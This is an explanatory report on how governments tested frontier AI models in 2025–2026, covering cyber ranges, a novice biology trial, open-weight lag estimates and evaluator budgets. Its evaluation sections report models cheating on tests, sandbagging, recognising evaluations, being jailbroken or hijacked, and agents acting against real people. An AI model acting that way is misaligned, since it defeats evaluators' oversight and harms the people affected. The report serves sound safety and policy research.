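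Experts scored 38% in the biology comparison, so a model that did 60% better got about 61% of the marks. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who got 44%. From late 2024, models could also write workable laboratory instructions. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus, and those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet. But models still failed to design plasmids (circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, for instance because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

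The self-replication tasks are simplified versions of what a model would have to do in the real world, where it would also need to complete them in sequence and avoid detection. The best score was 84% for obtaining computing power, but only 46% for installing a copy of the model on it. AISI thought it unlikely that any model at the time could have replicated itself in the real world.

AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. An expert took ten minutes to find a method that worked across a wide range of harmful biology requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another model released six months later. Safeguards improved, but unevenly. On one well-defended model, getting past them took five hours for harmful biology requests but about ten minutes for harmful requests on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to misuse. AISI concluded that the strength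 of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

For early warning, the trends in these results are more useful to governments than individual scores. Individual scores are harder to interpret, especially in biology, where the tests mostly measure what a model can write.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners do laboratory work, which governments also want to know. The study was private, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

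The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

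The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Four people with models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five people without models (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and those who succeeded did so about six days earlier. The gap in success rates just missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about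 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The transcripts suggest some reasons for the small effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, although AISI found that by mid-2025 a model could beat experts at diagnosing some laboratory problems from images.

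AISI has given a more worrying account of its own unpublished studies. It reports that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In the Boston trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. AISI published no figures for its claim, and its heavier users may have been more diligent, so the randomised Boston trial is better evidence.

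But that trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. Even if models doubled a participant's odds of finishing the core tasks, raising the completion rate to about 12%, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The result is also specific to the models and users tested. Most of the models were available in June 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. Hong and colleagues pointed out that specialised biology tools had since reduced errors in sequence analysis, one of the main problems for their participants. People may also get better at using models than these participants did after four hours of training. For these reasons, the researchers warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. However, some features of the trial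 made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one project.

The trial also shows how hard it would be to use NTIA's weapon grid. The trial took a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of work, and developers had already released newer models by the time it produced an answer.

### Cyber tests in 2026

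Cyber evaluations are much faster because they need no human participants. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks a year earlier.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

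OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, completing The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thought hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of models getting better in general at programming and working independently. If so, governments can't limit their cyber tests to models built for security work.

By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts; the earlier checkpoint had failed that range. A government that had tested only the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the newer one, which had the same name.

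In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024, based on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether a new, faster one had begun. Data on software tasks from METR, the nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

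In December, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no planned route for the attacker, whereas the earlier ranges contained planted weaknesses that together formed one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault.

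The models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Help Net Security reported that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI had intended by letting the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the models could get in from outside. AISI plans to fix the error and to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

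### Tests that become too easy

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Once two models solve it every time, evaluators can still use the range to compare their speed and cost, but not to measure how much more either could do.

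By May 2026, AISI's main set of cyber tasks had also become too easy for Mythos Preview. On every attempt, the model solved all six tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, so AISI could not find the task length at which the model would begin to fail, and its estimates for the newest models had very wide upper error margins.

AISI's main remedy is to build harder tests, including ranges with active defenders. It also limits each attempt on the main set to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a doubling time. The limit keeps results comparable between years, but AISI acknowledges that the published figures understate what the models can do.

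### How much effort to allow

Low token limits can greatly understate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the same models at different limits. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the most advanced models could reliably complete cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, they could reliably complete tasks that take a person about 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

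Longer tasks generally require more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first and understates models' abilities on the tasks that most worry officials. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A government that tests with a low limit could therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how quickly they are improving.

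AISI now tests models at several token budgets and reports how performance changes between them. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict the results of large runs from small ones. Extra tokens do not always help. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its normal budget, probably because it could not check its answers. Hacking tasks differ because the model can check whether an attack has worked.

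Eliciting a model's full capabilities can conflict with safety. AISI gave models internet access in some cyber tests because a human attacker would have it, and in July 2026 agents in one test used that access to act against real people. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access. Both Astra models still succeeded, but if a future model failed under such conditions, it could be only because the model lacked something an attacker would have.

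### Models that cheat or recognise a test

A model can also get a high score by cheating, without having the ability being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or breaking its rules to reach the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the testing software for the answer. All the models analysed cheated at least some of the time. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

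When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI instead uses another AI model to search the transcripts, and staff review them by hand before publishing a result. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, but it can't be certain because the review could have missed some. Cheating badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

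The opposite problem is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This would be more dangerous, because officials might approve a model they would otherwise restrict. AISI found that models can sandbag when instructed to. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs of sandbagging without instruction and found none, though in a few cases a model identified the task as an evaluation and acted differently.

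The search relied on what the models wrote, so it would miss a model that underperformed without mentioning it. AISI has also tried reading a model's internal activity. This worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate when a larger model was given a more complex task. One reason is that an honest mistake on a hard task can look deliberate.

Disguising the test is difficult too. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to conceal who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name, along with one of AISI's staff. There is still little evidence that models change their behaviour in tests to hide dangerous abilities, but the available checks are too weak to rule this out.

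### Little time, and shared tools

Evaluators may have little time for this checking before a release. AISI warned that pressure to move quickly could make it hard for outside evaluators to do the checks needed for a reliable result. Harder tests also take longer to run. A typical run of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy lasted almost two days, not counting the time needed to read the transcript.

AISI has responded partly by automating the work and publishing its software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, an evaluation framework that other governments, companies and researchers can use instead of building their own. It later added a toolkit for running agents in isolation and Inspect Scout, a program for analysing transcripts. Another of its tools, optstop, stops repeating a task once the results are stable, which saves computing power for tasks whose results are still uncertain.

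Shared software also makes results easier to compare. In 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute and AISI led a joint agent-testing exercise that focused on method. AISI noted that in earlier exercises, small changes in method could greatly affect the results. If two governments disagree about a model, they first have to find out whether they gave it the same tools and number of attempts. Inspect helps with this, but governments can't publish their most sensitive tasks along with the software.

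### From capability to harm

A model that can break into a simulated network may still fail against a real one. The Last Ones had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond. AISI also turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

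The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test's limits are therefore little reassurance for organisations with weaker defences. Haigh advised them to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to disconnect old systems they cannot monitor or update.

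Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts some sceptics' reasonable argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release led to no cyber catastrophe. This counts against the idea that a high score leads quickly to disaster. It is weaker evidence about how capable the models are, because AISI's Zero Energy tests ran without the cyber safeguards that a public release has, and an attacker also has to find a target, get in and avoid detection.

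Evaluators can narrow this gap by making tests more realistic. AISI said in April that it would add monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges, and would track how AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities perform on real systems. It has not yet published a measurement of how much the newest models would help a human attacker, which the Boston trial tried to measure for biology.

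## Open-weight models and the time left to respond, 2025 to 2026

The strongest models in AISI's cyber tests were closed, which gave governments time to make policy before open-weight models could do the same things. That time looked long in November 2024, when the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*.

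Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its model R1. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by counting the days between the first closed model to score at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. R1 lagged by 130 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). A US ban on publishing weights, one of the options NTIA had considered, would not have applied to DeepSeek.

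### What the US center measured

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares DeepSeek's R1 and two later models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best model. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

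CAISI tested how well models resist hijacking and jailbreaking. An AI agent is hijacked when it obeys malicious instructions that it comes across while working for a user. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents running on leading American models, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware inside the simulation. Jailbreaking means using a trick to get around a model's refusals. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

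The hijacking result matters most to businesses that use DeepSeek. The jailbreaking result is less useful for judging the threat from attackers, because they can remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This made the evaluation part of the commercial competition between American and foreign AI, as well as a way to warn of risks.

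CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI (2025) called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On the cyber test Cybench it scored 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 49.5%, so the open model with the strongest capabilities in a dangerous area was not always Chinese.

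In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) reported these results, among others:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag cyber tasks | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench, a private software test | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
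| SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME, school mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

To combine such scores, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

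p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescaled the models' ability scores so that a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

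DeepSeek's advantage was price. V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that its chart shows a widening gap while the independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. Lutnick's comments make the suspicion understandable, but CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it ran V4 Pro on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. CAISI's weighting is more open to question, because it counted each of the five fields equally and its only test of abstract reasoning was a set of puzzles on which V4 Pro did badly. V4 Pro's cyber score was also partly an estimate, because the model attempted only some of the tasks.

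CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was more favourable to a Chinese developer. It covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. Overall, GLM-5.2 resembled a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. No publicly available hijacking attack worked on it. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws.

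In June 2026, Republican Senator Budd cited the DeepSeek evaluations when he asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing (Budd, 2026).

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot opened its next large model, Kimi K3, to customers on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together in the interval and published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

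Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. The first model to complete it was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 100 days before Kimi K3's launch. By that measure, governments had a little over three months to respond. But Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

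Kimi K3 had matched what Mythos Preview could do occasionally, but not what the leading models could do reliably. A government has to decide in advance whether it is worried about occasional or reliable success. An attacker who can easily retry may need only one success in ten, while one who is likely to be caught after the first failure needs a more reliable model.

### Why the estimates differ

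Researchers have reached very different estimates of how far the same model lags behind the frontier. CAISI calculated the lag implied by the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself chose for V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives V4 Pro 52 points on its general index, compared with 60 for GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, converts scores on that index into a lag in months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers both short cyber tasks and simulated networks.

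| How V4 Pro was measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI's range The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | About 8 months |

Much of the difference comes from which tests are used. Developers may prepare a model for a public benchmark deliberately, or the benchmark's questions may end up in the training data. Compared with American models, V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek's own report left out. Tests that models have nearly solved also hide differences between them. Long tasks reveal more because a model has to keep following a plan for hours. AISI still treats its ranges, which are long tasks, as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

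Comparisons between open and closed models also depend on which closed models are tested. On 23 November the Israeli security company A Security published a test in which the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in simulated web applications, more than any closed model tested. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, so none of Anthropic's were included. The models also ran inside A Security's own product. The result is relevant to someone choosing a tool for finding flaws in web applications, but it does not mean that open models have caught up in hacking generally.

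Researchers also measure the lag at different times. Raschka measures it on the day the weights come out, when it is shortest. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) averages it over every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in its estimate from 2025. This method gives shorter lags than one that counts any lead, because it ignores small differences in score.

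The measured lag between open and closed models depends on the date on which it is counted. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026. In HeadTopics' account of Raschka's figures, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, but 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached that score, so the lag was about a month longer even though neither model had changed.

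None of these methods measures time from the end of training. A company may have a closed model for months before releasing it, and a government with early access can start work then. CAISI's figure also compares American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones. The two comparisons give similar results only while the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

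Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain part of the difference between skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers it as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible because a developer can collect a closed model's answers to ordinary questions in bulk, while filters block many of its answers about hacking. If so, open models would catch up more slowly on the abilities that developers of closed models guard best.

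AISI found that the gap in cyber abilities was six to ten months for most of 2025 and had narrowed to four to seven months by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. This estimate predates the release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights.

In September, the browser maker Mozilla estimated a general gap of 4.4 months between open and closed models. It calculated that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models. METR's data also imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for recent models, which would make any catching up much slower.

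### A developer's attempt to hold back an ability

Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and released the weights twelve days after opening the model to customers. It had removed dangerous cybersecurity material from the training data. The finished model solved 81% of the problems on one of Moonshot's cyber tests, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

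Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the previous model had scored 33 on Moonshot's test. Moonshot concluded that better general programming data had improved the model's cyber skills. On another widely used cyber benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three percentage points of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Mythos 5 in June, less than five months earlier.

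One benchmark cannot show that the two models are equally dangerous, and nobody has published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's ranges. But the episode is evidence against relying on data filtering as a main defence. Removing the obvious material lowered the model's score by about ten points, while general progress raised it by far more. Filtering may work better in biology, where a model needs specialised facts that it is less likely to work out from ordinary text.

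### Whether a response can arrive in time

A government has to notice that a closed model has a dangerous ability, confirm it, choose a response and carry it out. The response arrives before an open model has the ability only if

detection + evaluation + decision + implementation < runway

The public record gives some idea of how long evaluation takes. CAISI published its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release, and those on GLM-5.2 after 22 days. The joint report on Kimi K3 took a week but used only a few tests. The other durations here are assumptions: 14 days for detection, 45 for a decision and 90 to put a new rule into force. Adding 21 days for evaluation brings the total to 170 days.

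| Runway | Where the figure comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | Epoch AI's estimate in 2024 | 195 days to spare |
| 243 days | CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro | 73 days to spare |
| 198 days | Midpoint of Epoch AI's cyber estimate, October 2026 | 28 days to spare |
| 122 days | Epoch AI's general average, early 2026 | 48 days late |
| 64 days | Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 106 days late |

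Whether the same government responds in time depends on which estimate is right. The cyber estimate is the relevant one for a hacking threat, but it leaves 28 spare days, which a single delayed meeting or court challenge could use up. The estimates are also based on past models, and the next open model may arrive sooner.

Faster testing would help little. Even if evaluation took no time, the total would be 149 days, which is longer than a four-month runway. The slow stages are the decision and its implementation. If officials had agreed on a threshold and drafted the rule beforehand, as NTIA recommended, and these stages took 7 and 30 days, the total would fall to 72 days. That is 50 days shorter than a four-month runway but eight days longer than a 64-day one. If a company also gave evaluators the closed model 30 days before its release, officials could respond in time even with the 64-day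 runway.

The calculation applies to rules meant to stop a release, not to defences, which are useful even if they are late. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, since defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up.

### What to watch after release

After a release, the evidence of how people use an open-weight model is spread across companies that each see a part.

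CAISI has used download counts from model-hosting sites to measure adoption. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point. The counts are useful for deciding which models to test first, but they are a poor measure of danger because a single download can supply a service with millions of users or give a criminal group all it needs.

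Adapted copies are harder to follow. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, according to the Stanford analysis in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. A copy can also appear under another name. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes how the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 with some government funding, and how people who checked its configuration files found that it was adapted from DeepSeek V3. This check works only when a model's files are public.

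Evaluators can download adapted copies and test whether the safeguards still work. CAISI has not done this. It tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact and described the results as a lower bound on misuse. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Testing a version with the safeguards removed, much as OpenAI had proposed to NTIA, would better show what an attacker could do.

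Companies that host open models for customers can best see how people use them. They can see requests, look for attacks and close accounts. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, can see which ones are gaining users. Chinese models' share of business use there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to a report cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). When people run a model on their own machines, neither hosting companies nor the developer can see how they use it.

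Outside researchers sometimes notice what others have missed. The research firm Cohere Labs found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models, running on Cohere's own equipment, tried to upload a line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Colville reports that other security companies reproduced the finding and thought it was probably an accident of training. A short evaluation at release would very likely have missed something so rare.

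### What remains possible

Running the largest open models takes a lot of equipment. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware reports that on Artificial Analysis' index, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Someone with one chip is therefore much further behind than the headline gap suggests.

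Most attackers would find it easier to rent access to an open-weight model than to host one themselves. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its cyber ranges would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at DeepSeek's advertised price, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because attackers are likely to rent, hosting companies are a practical place for controls. Governments could ask or require them to check customers, filter dangerous requests and report misuse. Any company that sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and bills more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot should therefore know who the largest hosts are, though a foreign government may not.

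Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because developers need them to train the next model and hosts need them to serve many users. But controls on hosts and chips work less well against small models and foreign hosts. American chip controls have also encouraged Chinese developers to make more efficient models, which are easier for everyone to run.

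Defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Britain's NCSC has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in defence. Open models can help with this. According to @IT, closed models refused to help Hugging Face when attackers broke into its systems, so the company used one of Z.ai's GLM models instead. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this claim overstated. The article also describes a filter from Mistral that any host can add to an open model. Such filters protect a responsible host's customers but don't stop an attacker from running the model without one.

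### Whether to restrict open weights

Kimi K3 intensified the dispute in Washington. Some officials wanted to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using their models, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. In late July, the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and others published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, which Google and OpenAI signed a day later. More than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed, and the government did not ban Kimi K3, according to FuneralAI's *Open Models are the United Front of AI*.

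Anthropic, which was not among the early signatories, argues that open models lack adequate safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Safeguards on closed models also fail. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass them in models from xAI and Google. But a company can repair its closed model after such a discovery, while the copies of an open model can't all be repaired. Defenders of open models reply that making a biological or nuclear weapon involves practical obstacles that a model does not remove. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because a model can carry out much of the attack itself.

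A ban on American companies using Kimi K3 would have addressed only some of these dangers. It could have reduced dependence on Chinese developers and protected companies from hijacked agents. But criminals and foreign hackers could still have downloaded the weights, and American defenders would have lost a tool. Hindustan Times reported that uncertainty over access to American closed models was pushing customers towards Chinese open ones.

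Beijing and the developers will mostly decide whether China keeps publishing such models. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reports that Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai in July, and that two days later Alibaba, which had kept its previous Qwen model closed, announced that the newest would be open. But China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models. At another conference in November, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged that openness could amplify safety problems and said the company was considering limits on some abilities. An agreement on testing before publication might therefore achieve something that American restrictions can't.

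Many people in Washington want a longer lead over China so that the United States can slow down and regulate. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI recalls asking them how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. A government could at least calculate how large a lead it needs for preparing defences, based on how long its own response takes.

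## Staff, pay and budgets, 2025 to 2026

How fast a government can respond to a new model depends partly on how many people it employs to test models and explain the results. The US center had only 20 to 30 full-time employees in 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, wants the center to grow. AISI had more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy.

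| | US center | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million for fiscal 2026, or about $15 million with a loan | £66 million a year (about $88 million), before the October 2026 Budget |
| Staff, 2026 | 20 to 30 full-time | Over 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Technical share | Most | Roughly 86% to 91% |
| Pay limit | $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses (2025) | £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders (May 2026) |
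| Hiring route | Federal hiring, with a faster procedure for AI posts until 2028 | Government posts, often taken as a "tour of duty" |
| Computing power | Paid for from a small budget | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing |

AISI's technical share is an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which found that organisations like AISI have about six to ten technical staff for each person in a support role.

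The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the EU's AI Office in May 2024, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technology specialists. The office also promotes AI in Europe and supervises companies under the AI Act, so its head count is a poor guide to how many people there test models.

### The American figures

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same amount as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In the wording that Federal Budget IQ quotes, the $10 million is a maximum, while NIST had to spend "no less than" $55 million on its AI research.

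The $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. It is reasonable to count the loan because it was meant for building evaluation tools and testing models, but it is not permanent income. If Congress only repeated its $10 million appropriation, the center would have a third less to spend in 2027.

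Because of the loan, news reports differ on how much larger AISI's budget is than the US center's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times the center's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. AISI's £66 million is nearly nine times $10 million and nearly six times $15 million.

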